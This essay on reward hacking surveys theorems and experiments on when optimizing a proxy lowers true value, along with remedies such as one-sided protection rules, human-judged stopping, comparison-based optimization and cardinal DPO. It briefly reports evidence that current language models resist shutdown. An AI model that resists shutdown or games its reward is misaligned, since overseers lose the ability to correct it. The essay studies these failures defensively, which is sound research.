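Experiments also provide some evidence. Pan and colleagues divided the mistakes in proxies into three types, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). The first is misweighting, the mistake a tradeoff proxy makes. The others are ontological errors (roughly, measuring a different thing from the one intended) and scope errors (roughly, measuring the intended thing over too small a part of the world). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that they wrote flawed proxies for nine settings, and that optimizing the proxy led to worse true performance in five of them. That is a high rate, but the experimenters chose the flaws, so it doesn't show how often designers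 make such mistakes by accident.

### Why two reward functions almost never rise together

Designers might hope for weights that are wrong but harmless, so that no gain on the proxy lowers true value. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if an agent could change its policy to raise its expected total reward under one while lowering it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

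One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy gives 1 for each room. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because it always scores two rooms above one, and even the two least valuable rooms (2.5 together) are worth more than the kitchen. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, even though they are worth less.

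Even the harmless version becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning only the kitchen, 60% of the time, has a proxy value of 0.6 and a true value of 1.2. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, even though all three directions are right.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On any set of policies that includes some policy along with every slight variation of it, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. If the agent can nudge those frequencies in every possible direction, and two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some nudge will raise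 one sum and lower the other. The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both sets still contain all the slight variations of some policy.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. You can find one by gradually changing the true rewards until two policies that used to differ in value are tied, and stopping before their order reverses. This result fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, a small gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The paper also proves the main theorem more generally, by comparing the directions in which the two values rise fastest. If these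 directions differ at any policy where both values can change, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other.

These results set a very demanding standard. Suppose the recommender's designers get everything right except the weight on revenue, which they set to 1.1 instead of 1. The pair is hackable, but the optimizer still reaches 19.98 out of a possible 20. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice.

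Later definitions are less strict. Laidlaw and colleagues consider proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, they count such a proxy as hackable only if optimizing it yields less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to leave the recommender alone, the proxy is hackable when it counts revenue five times, but not when it counts it four times.

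*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* raises the related objection that neither hackability nor Cross and colleagues' η separates harm from a merely imperfect result. It proposes counting an outcome as harmful only if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent. To measure how harmful the outcome is, it adds a second reference point, the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, where a designer might want a beautiful city, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks or one containing only air. For the recommender, we could use the state with all four attributes at zero. Ending at 14.1 would then lose about 12% of the starting value, and ending at 10 would lose 38%. This seems like the right way to judge a direction-only rule, which is mainly meant to avoid harm rather than to find the best state.

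### Adding a one-sided rule

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the policies available to an agent or the amount of optimization. A one-sided rule limits the available policies, and it provides a guarantee that no tradeoff proxy can give by itself.

The guarantee builds on a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about frozen attributes. Write the true value as U(named, protected). Let the proxy be the true value function with the protected attributes fixed at their starting levels:

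proxy(named) = U(named, protected at the start).

If the robot never changes the protected attributes, the proxy equals the true value in every state it can reach, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

Now let the protected attributes rise but not fall. Since U increases with each of them,

U(named, protected now) ≥ U(named, protected at the start) = proxy(named).

The two sides were equal at the start, so true value increases by at least as much as the proxy does.

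This doesn't require value to be a weighted sum. Suppose the restaurant's value is m × s, where m is the number of meals in hundreds and s is satisfaction. It starts with 300 meals and a satisfaction of 5, and the rule keeps satisfaction from falling below 5, so the proxy is 5m. If the restaurant moves to 400 meals and a satisfaction of 6, the proxy rises from 15 to 20, while true value rises from 15 to 24.

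In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses up resources, so an optimizer gains nothing by raising an attribute that isn't in its proxy. Freezing such an attribute therefore leads to the same result as a one-sided rule that only forbids lowering it. The two rules differ when improving one attribute also improves another. If better engagement also improves community well-being, freezing well-being would forbid the change, while a one-sided rule would allow it.

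The bound requires correct weights among the named attributes. Without weights, the rule guarantees only that true value can't fall, whatever the true weights are. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem because the rule uses the proxy only to choose among changes that are improvements under every increasing value function. The theorem is about all the other changes, which are improvements under some weights and losses under others.

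Both guarantees apply to what actually happens, while an optimizer has to rely on predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how quickly prediction errors can add up. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and its model of the world misplaces at most 1% of the probability of what happens next. The model could still rank two policies in the wrong order. If the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, for a maximum total of 10, this can happen only when the true gap between the policies or the predicted one is about 0.83 or less. If it plans 100 steps ahead, for a maximum of 100, both gaps could be as large as 50. The same kind of error could make an agent expect well-being to hold steady when it is about to fall. A one-sided rule is therefore more reliable for changes whose effects appear quickly.

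### The recommender under five objectives

The recommender starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) as before, in the order revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being, and its true value is still the plain sum. A strong optimizer ends in very different places depending on what the designers give it:

| What the optimizer gets | Where it ends | True value | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true value function | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | +4 |
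| A + B, with C and D protected | (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 19.5 | +3.5 |
| No weights, with all four protected (worst case) | (2, 2, 7.5, 6) | 17.5 | +1.5 |
| A + B alone | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| All four attributes with the worst weights | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | −6 |

In the second result, C and D are at 6, so their squares use 72 of the budget and leave 28 for the squares of A and B. The sum A + B is largest when each square is 14, which makes A and B about 3.74 each. This captures 87% of the possible gain without the designers having to specify how much diversity or well-being is worth.

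They don't need very accurate weights for A and B either. If the optimizer gave weight only to revenue and drove engagement to zero, while the rule still protected C and D, the true value would end at 17.3. In this example, protecting the two hard-to-measure attributes matters more than weighting the other two correctly.

A total of 17.5 is guaranteed only if the optimizer continues until no permitted gain is left. One team reached this total earlier by raising diversity first. No other use of the slack gives a lower total, because each extra unit of budget raises an attribute by less than the previous unit did, and raises a high attribute by less than a low one. If the optimizer stops early, only the original total of 16 is guaranteed.

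The tradeoff-proxy theorem gives the same figure. Protecting all four attributes shrinks the feasible set to the starting state and the states that dominate it. The frontier of this smaller set is the part of the old frontier that dominates the start, and its worst point has a value of 17.5. So if an optimizer has the right directions but the worst possible weights, the one-sided rule raises the final value from 10 to 17.5.

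The size of the gain, unlike the guarantee against loss, depends on the true weights. Suppose well-being counts a hundred times as much as each of the others. The starting state is then worth 610 and the best state about 1,000. If the optimizer spends all the unused budget on revenue, true value rises by only 2.9, less than 1% of the possible gain. Since the designers don't know the weights, they can be sure that the system won't make things worse, but not that it will make them noticeably better.

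### When the start is already on the frontier

A one-sided rule can improve the outcome only when there is room to increase one attribute without decreasing another. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) instead. This state is also worth 16, but the squares of its attributes add up to exactly 100, so any increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another. The no-weights rule therefore permits no change, which leaves the designers 4 units short of the best state.

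Knowing the weights of A and B doesn't help here, because revenue and engagement are already equal. It would help at (1, 7, 1, 7), which is also on the frontier and worth 16. The optimizer can then trade engagement for revenue until both are at 5, which raises the total to 18 without changing diversity or well-being.

A small tolerance, like the one Spotify allows for its guardrail metrics, can allow much more improvement. Suppose diversity and well-being can each fall by up to one unit from the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7). An optimizer that maximizes A + B then reaches 19.5, the same as before. Without any weights, the worst result is about 15.87, which happens if the optimizer cuts well-being to 6 and uses the freed resources to raise diversity. The designers risk a loss of 0.13 for a possible gain of 3.5. But if well-being counts a hundred times as much as the rest, the same tolerance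 could lead to a loss of about 99, so designers need at least a rough idea of the weights to choose a tolerance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way to improve on such a state without protecting anything. They assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it cuts an unnamed attribute only to free resources for a gain in a named one. The proxy must then name the most sensitive attributes, those where a unit of resources adds the most value. At (1, 1, 7, 7), a unit of budget adds seven times as much value when it goes to revenue or engagement as when it goes to diversity or well-being. They prove that gains on such a proxy are true gains as long as the state stays close enough to where it started. In the recommender, maximizing A + B helps until all four attributes reach 5 and does harm after that. The designers must therefore know which attributes are most sensitive, how to weigh them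 against each other, and when to stop.

### When are the weights worth paying for?

Compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for unlimited damage, is a poor predictor of whether an incomplete proxy will do harm. Neth points out the two weaknesses described earlier and also gives an example where the condition holds but the proxy does no harm. Value is x + 2y, the proxy counts only y, the budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. Increasing x uses so much of the budget that the best feasible state has x = 0, and an optimizer that maximizes y reaches that same state.

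Neth's alternative conditions concern how balanced a good world has to be. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, some unnamed attribute is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy pushes all unnamed attributes to their floors, so under this condition it can't end at a best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a fair settlement wouldn't leave everyone absent from the negotiation with nothing. But a state can fall short of the best without being worse than today's, so Neth also proposes Actual Balance, the stronger condition that driving some unnamed attribute to its floor would always leave the world worse than today.

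Checking Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Neth notes that the ranking doesn't have to be complete. Checking Minimal Balance requires even less, because it depends only on which states are best. But knowing only the directions of improvement is not enough to check Actual Balance. A state with more revenue but no well-being is better than the present state on one attribute and worse on another, so someone has to judge whether the extra revenue could ever make up for the lost well-being. This is a crude judgment about trade-offs, and many people could make it confidently without being able to name an exchange rate.

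Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommender fails it from (2, 2, 6, 6), because the best state with diversity at zero and the best state with well-being at zero are each worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. Yet maximizing A + B still does harm, because it drives both unnamed attributes to zero, and the best state with both at zero is worth only 14.1. It is enough for today's state to be better than every feasible state that has all the unnamed attributes at their floors, and the recommender meets this weaker condition.

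If optimizing a proxy would do harm or miss out on a lot of value, a designer could give up some value to learn the true weights. Neth suggests doing this if the value given up is no more than the ideal proxy loss, which is the difference in value between the best state and the state that maximizes the proxy. If several states maximize the proxy, Neth suggests assuming the worst of them. For the recommender with A + B alone, the loss is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9.

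This test compares finding the true weights with optimizing the proxy, but the designers could also do nothing. Suppose finding the weights uses up 5 units of value. That is less than 5.9, so the test favours finding them. But the designers would end up with 20 − 5 = 15, and they already have 16. Neth's second measure, the actual proxy loss, covers this case. It is today's value minus the value reached by optimizing the proxy, which is about 1.9 here. When it is positive, doing nothing beats optimizing the proxy, and the weights are worth at most the difference between the two losses, which is 4 here.

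A one-sided rule reduces the effort worth spending on a full set of weights. If the designers can protect diversity and well-being while maximizing A + B, the ideal proxy loss is only about 0.5, so specifying every weight is hardly worth the effort. If they have no weights and protect everything, the loss is at most 2.5 once the optimizer has used up the slack, but it is the full 4 from (1, 1, 7, 7), where the rule permits no change.

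## Is it enough to know whether things are getting better or worse overall?

The one-sided rule permits no change at (1, 1, 7, 7), but suppose a person can reliably tell which of two whole states of the recommender is better. If revenue rises from 1 to 2 and diversity falls from 7 to about 6.8, the total rises from 16 to about 16.8, and this person would approve the change without having to list any attributes or name any weights. In theory, such judgments are enough to find the best feasible state.

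### Each verdict applies the weights

To approve that change, the judge has to treat one unit of revenue as worth more than 0.22 units of diversity. Every verdict on a conflict between attributes includes a judgment like this, which is why verdicts settle many more comparisons than signs do. With ten independent attributes, signs determine which state is better in only about one random pair in 512, while the judge decides every pair.

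Anyone who collects enough verdicts can work out the weights. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when value changes smoothly. Comparing a state with another one a small step away then shows roughly whether the step goes with or against the gradient. With well-chosen steps, their algorithm recovers the direction of the gradient, which gives the local exchange rates between all the attributes. The number of comparisons grows as n·log(1/ε), where n is the number of attributes and ε is the allowed error, and they prove that no method can do better. Ge and colleagues needed about as many questions to learn the weights of a linear value function. Tao and Zhang's method doesn't require value to be linear, but the weights it finds hold only near the state where the judge gave the verdicts.

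Tao and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to check a guess about the weights doesn't depend on the number of attributes. However, their algorithm uses 3,516 comparisons to be right at least two thirds of the time, so with only a few attributes it is probably quicker to estimate the weights from scratch.

Judgments of better or worse don't reveal how much better one state is than another. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives three functions of the distance from a target: the distance itself, a logarithm of it, and a version with a sudden jump. All three rank every pair of points the same way, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The paper therefore develops a theory of optimization that assumes only a preference between any two points, not a value function. This should appeal to people who doubt that value is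 a number, but the theory doesn't cover a judge with incomplete preferences, because it requires an answer for every pair.

### Finding the best state by asking "better or worse?"

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) compares the task to an eye test, where the optician changes a lens and asks whether the patient sees better or worse. The paper's algorithm picks one setting at random, searches for its best level while holding the others fixed, then repeats with another setting.

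In the restaurant, the settings might be how much to spend on the ingredients for each meal and how many waiters to hire. Suppose one round adjusts ingredient spending, which can be anything from $0 to $16. With the current number of waiters, the best amount is $6.60, but nobody knows that. Suppose also that the owner prefers whichever option is closer to it. The search halves the range by comparing the middle with the points halfway to each end:

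1. The owner prefers $8 to both $4 and $12, so the best amount is between $4 and $12.
2. The owner prefers $6 to $8, so it is between $4 and $8.
3. The owner prefers $6 to $5 but $7 to $6, so it is between $6 and $8.
4. The owner prefers $6.50 to $7, so it is between $6 and $7.

Six answers have narrowed the range from $16 to $1. Spending more per meal improves the food but leaves money for fewer meals, so the signs alone would not have decided any of these comparisons. The search changes spending and staffing directly, so the owner never has to score meals or satisfaction.

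The number of answers the search needs depends on how reliable they are. Jamieson and colleagues assume that value has a single, rounded peak. If the judge is right with a fixed probability above one half, however close the options are, the remaining error shrinks exponentially as answers accumulate. If the judge gets less reliable as the options get closer, as people do, the error typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so a result ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many. Numerical scores with random errors don't improve on this rate, even with the best possible method.

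Comparisons work much better when the judge never errs. To become a hundred times more accurate, the method in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) needs only about ten times as many comparisons, while an earlier method needed a hundred times as many. The total grows in proportion to the number of attributes, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a wide range of accuracies, this matches the best possible result with exact numerical values. A correct answer about which option is better is therefore nearly as useful as a precise score.

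Finding the direction of improvement takes many more comparisons when the judge may be wrong. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) studies judges whose accuracy falls smoothly as the options get closer in value. Its method estimates the gradient to within a typical error of ε using about d²/ε⁴ comparisons, where d is the number of attributes, or d²/ε³ if value is smoother. For ten attributes and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives a million comparisons, before constant factors, compared with about 33 from the formula for a judge who never errs.

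Real users may also ignore the options they get. *Dueling Optimization with a Monotone Adversary* (Blum, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a music service that suggests songs to a listener, who can play one of them or search for something better. Suppose the service describes songs by tempo and loudness, the listener's ideal is (8, 8), and the service suggests (5, 5) and (6, 4). The listener instead plays (5, 7), which is closer to the ideal than either suggestion. This is better for the listener, but it would break an algorithm like the one by Jamieson and colleagues, because the choice doesn't show which of the two suggestions was better.

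Blum and colleagues solve this with a simple procedure. In each round, the service suggests its current best song and another song a random step away, then keeps whichever one the listener plays. The song it keeps is never worse than the current best, so a bad step does no lasting harm. A step of the right size has a fixed chance of closing some share of the remaining gap, and that share is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of features. The procedure needs about d·log²(1/ε) rounds to come within ε of the best song. If the loss in each round is how far the worse suggestion falls short of the best song, the total loss grows only in proportion to d, however long the service runs.

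Longer lists of suggestions barely reduce the number of rounds needed. Blum and colleagues prove that with m suggestions per round, the number of rounds any method needs grows at least as fast as d/log m. They leave open what happens when listeners sometimes choose something worse.

### A first step without the destination

People often seem surer about which way to move than about where to stop. *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to ethics. It concludes that people should be slightly more impartial than they are now and should pay more attention to how much good their donations do. Someone can accept both conclusions and still reject the extreme view that impartial concern overrides everything else.

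This seems right, and it can produce agreement between people with very different theories. Suppose impartiality runs from 0 to 10 and society is at 2. Three people think the best levels are 3, 6 and 10, and each thinks that moving towards their favoured level always helps. All three support a move from 2 to 3. At 3 the agreement ends because the first person wants to stop, but an optimizer that treated "more impartial" as its goal would go straight to 10. The argument therefore justifies only a limited step, after which everyone has to reassess whether to go further.

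The post also concedes that knowing the local direction isn't always enough, since things may have to get worse before they can get much better. A canteen that would do well as a fine restaurant might do badly halfway through the conversion, with high prices and plastic trays. A search that accepts only small improvements would leave it a canteen. The theorems about comparisons avoid this problem by assuming a value function without such dips. A judge of whole states could compare the canteen with the finished restaurant, but only if someone could describe the restaurant accurately enough.

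### Stopping, or changing the goal

So far, the judge has compared every option before the search moved on. In Neth's chill optimization, the judge only has to notice when things start to get worse overall. The designer then stops the system, tries to build a better proxy and repeats the process.

Maximizing A + B from (2, 2, 6, 6) can take the recommender through its best state on the way to a worse one. A judge who stopped the optimizer at the best state would get the full gain of 4, even though the proxy left out half of what matters. This would be partly luck, since a different route could have missed that state. Neth says that chill optimization might never reach the best state, and that value might start to fall immediately. Chill optimization is meant to stop a decline early, whatever the proxy left out.

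In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more ambitious interactive scheme, the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and sends the robot either a new proxy or a signal to switch off. In the worst case, even this doesn't help, because the robot could raise a named attribute by a tiny amount while destroying a large amount of an unnamed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the only way to guarantee no loss against such a robot is to switch it off at once.

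In the version that reaches the best state, the robot trades only between the most sensitive attribute, where a unit of budget adds the most value, and the least sensitive, where it adds the least. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the human might first name revenue and diversity. Their squares add up to 50, so the robot moves both to 5, and the total rises from 16 to 18. The human then names engagement and well-being, the robot moves them to 5 as well, and the total reaches 20.

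This worked in two rounds because the human knew the sensitivities and gave the robot the correct weights for each pair. If diversity had counted double, the robot would have needed a different proxy and stopping point. The human therefore still has to specify the weights, two at a time.

Judgments of whether the whole state got better or worse could probably replace them. The human could name any two attributes, have the robot trade one for the other while the rest stay fixed, and use a binary search to find where the trade stops helping. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state is the best one if no such trade helps and the budget is used up. This would take more rounds, since ten attributes make 45 pairs. The robot would also still need a complete list of attributes and a way to measure each one, so that it could hold the others fixed.

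### When the judge notices too late

Neth's main doubt about chill optimization is whether anyone can tell that value is falling, especially when effects take time to appear. To see how much a delay matters, suppose the recommender's revenue and engagement each rise by 0.1 a week, starting at 2, and the optimizer uses up the slack before it cuts diversity and well-being. The true total then peaks at 20 in week 30.

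Now suppose the judge sees revenue and engagement immediately but sees diversity and well-being only as they were some weeks ago:

| Delay | When the total seems to peak | True total then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Week 30 | 20 |
| 10 weeks | Week 40 | 19.5 |
| 20 weeks | Week 50 | 16 |

With a delay of 20 weeks, the judge believes in week 50 that the total is 24, although it has actually fallen back to where it started. With a much longer delay, the optimizer finishes before the judge can see any decline, and the total ends at about 14.1.

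The harm from a delay depends on how far the optimizer moves during it. If the optimizer moved at half the speed, a 20-week delay would do no more harm than the 10-week delay in the table. One version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme similarly requires that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. A very fast optimizer violates this requirement even if people notice problems within days.

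Some losses may never become visible. A judge who overlooked users' sleep, as the recommender's designers did in an earlier example, would see a gain of about 3.5 when the true total had dropped by about 0.5. A judge who compares whole states doesn't have to list their attributes, but still has to notice every attribute the list would have included.

Value can also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile actors, either of which could make a useful system look harmful. An improvement from another source could also hide the damage a system does. A company can run A/B tests to separate these effects, as Spotify does, but a system that affects everyone leaves no comparison group.

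Automatic monitoring doesn't avoid these problems. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below suggests that the system is over-optimizing the proxy. This requires a continuous record of the true reward, so it works only where someone can already measure what the proxy stands in for.

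A judge who notices in time must still be able to stop the system. Neth points out that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimizing, and that there is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks that making systems accept shutdown is more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state. Neth may be right, but stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done.

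### Stopping without a judge

If a designer knows roughly how far the proxy is from the true goal, they can work out in advance when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived such a rule from geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Since expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, they treat these frequencies as a policy's coordinates in a many-dimensional space. Each reward function then has a direction in this space in which reward rises fastest. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat sides.

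An optimizer that starts inside the solid first moves along the proxy's arrow. If this arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, true reward rises too. When the path hits a side of the solid, it turns to follow the surface. The proxy keeps rising, though more slowly, but true reward falls if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from its arrow, which may happen.

Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the two arrows. A move cannot reduce true reward if it is within 90° − θ of the proxy's arrow, because it is then within 90° of every arrow the true reward could have. The designer can check this by measuring the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved. The optimizer should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times its value along the proxy's arrow. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half that value.

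The same geometry works for attributes if value is linear in them. In the restaurant example, the optimizer gave up all the meals because it gained 1.1 points of satisfaction for every hundred meals lost. With m as hundreds of meals and s as points of satisfaction, the proxy m + s is about 18 degrees from the true value 2m + s, so the rule allows moves up to about 72 degrees from the proxy's direction. The exchange is at 87 degrees, so the optimizer doesn't make it and avoids a fall in value from 13 to 9.4. But m + 2s is also about 18 degrees from the proxy. If that were the owner's true value, the optimizer would miss a rise from 14 to 18.8 by stopping.

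An angle bound limits how wrong the weights can be, and knowing the signs of the weights is enough to provide one. If someone knows only that ten attributes are all good, the true arrow could be up to about 72 degrees from the arrow for equal weights. The rule then permits only moves within about 18 degrees of the equal-weights arrow, and no such move lowers any of the ten attributes. Stopping by angle is therefore a stricter version of dominance when only the signs are known.

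Karwowski and colleagues tested their early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of true reward, depending on the type of world, and the loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The experimenters could calculate the angle because they had constructed both rewards, but a designer would have to rely on a bound. A bound that is too large only makes the optimizer stop too soon, while one that is too small can lead to a result as bad as having no rule.

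Later work replaced the angle with the correlation under a reference policy that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define hacking. They penalized policies for departing from the reference policy, more heavily when the correlation was weak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further and trains the agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then

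true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. The two factors r and √(1 − r²) are the cosine and sine of an angle, so the geometry is similar. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is about 0.38 when χ² is 1.5. When χ² is 5, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.4. The same gain on the proxy is therefore less trustworthy when it comes from a more drastic change in behaviour. The bound also covers only policies that stay within situations and actions that already occur under the reference policy. Outside them, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

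Limiting the agent's capabilities is another way to limit the damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy with that much information leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem shows only that such a proxy and limit exist, so a designer would still have to find both.

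## What is lost when AI models are trained only on which answer is better?

Developers of language models already rely on judgments of better and worse, but the people they hire compare single answers rather than whole states of the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used by all the leading labs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely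 relative to the other.

Each mark showing which answer is better gives the direction of improvement for one prompt. But a model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so a change that improves some answers often makes others worse. If we treat the quality of the answer to each prompt as an attribute, training has to trade these attributes against each other, and the marks don't include how much weight each attribute should get.

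### The same marks, two different best models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from data that records only which answer is better. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the right dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy birthday verse. Model 2 gets the dose wrong but writes a charming verse. A clinic and a greeting-card company both mark the right dose and the charming verse as better, so an algorithm gets the same data from each and must choose the same model for both. But the clinic is better off with Model 1 and the card company with Model 2, so the algorithm chooses the wrong model for one of them, however many comparisons it gets.

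This is the same problem as the restaurant's choice between plans P and Q, with prompts in place of meals and satisfaction. The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The clinic and the card company would give different answers if asked which whole model they preferred, or whether they would rather fix the dose or the verse. So the missing information is about trade-offs between prompts, and it doesn't have to be numerical. Whitfill and Slocum ask for numbers because comparing whole models is slow. They suggest a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

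They also checked whether such trade-offs occur in training by following 100 prompts through a DPO run. The average loss fell, as it should, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. On those prompts, training had made the better answer less likely relative to the worse one, even though nobody had decided that those prompts mattered less.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

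To get the weights, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, and the labellers reported that naming a price took only about 6% to 10% longer than marking the better answer. One labeller put a high value on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures. A more formal definition of "nuclear family" got a price about fifty times lower. Whitfill and Slocum then developed cardinal DPO, a version of DPO in which the strength of the model's preference for one answer over another has to match the price, in addition to the model preferring the better answer.

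Their cleanest test uses two models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model is better overall. Training could choose any mixture of the two, and Whitfill and Slocum counted it as correct if it put more weight on the model the labeller preferred. Cardinal DPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeller liked both models equally.)

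In this set-up, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, while cardinal DPO adds up the prices. Counting wins gives every prompt equal weight, and 83% is about what we should expect from such a rule. If the three differences in value are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the model with more wins also has the higher total 84% of the time. With very many prompts, this falls only to 79%. But if one prompt in a hundred matters a hundred times as much as each of the others, it falls to about 56%. The case for asking about prices therefore depends on how unequal the stakes are, and they are presumably very unequal for a model that answers both medical questions and requests for birthday verses.

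In a second experiment, an existing reward model played the role of the human. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences between its scores, and ordinary DPO learned only which answer scored higher. Cardinal DPO ended with a 50% higher average score, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. That is a large gain, but real people don't provide exact differences. The third experiment used the labellers' real prices:

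| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Favours the preferred answer, pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pairs that Cardinal DPO got right mattered more, though it didn't get more of them right overall. It was somewhat less accurate on style but more accurate on substance.

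These last results are fragile. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for them, and cardinal DPO's price-weighted score ranged from 28% to 76% as they varied one training setting, though it always stayed ahead of ordinary DPO. The model, Mistral-7B, is small and by now old. The labellers stated prices but never paid them, and they agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. Even the three-prompt test's lead of seven percentage points may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

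Stated prices can also depend on arbitrary numbers, as in the experiments with social security digits. That might do less damage here, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by how much those prices vary. If an arbitrary number doubles all of someone's prices, it also doubles how much they vary, so the division cancels the doubling.

### Reading strengths out of choice frequencies

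Ordinary preference training does use strengths of preference, but it infers them. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which is the logistic curve that appeared earlier in the estimates for people who make mistakes. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a person picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A reward gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they pick it 95% of the time. The same formula converts frequencies back into gaps, so an answer that wins 95% of the time counts as three times as large an improvement as one that wins 73% of the time.

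The size of the gap in value between two answers matters even for a single prompt, because training penalizes moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, training ideally produces the Boltzmann optimizer described earlier, so a larger gap makes the better answer more likely. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two value functions that rank answers the same way lead to the same policy without the penalty, but generally not with it.

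How much better one answer is can be inferred from how often it is preferred if one person compares the same two answers many times and makes mistakes at the rate the formula predicts. This fails when the choice is obvious. Whitfill and Slocum object that the formula makes avoiding a glaring spelling error as important as replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases. Most data sets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from other pairs that look similar.

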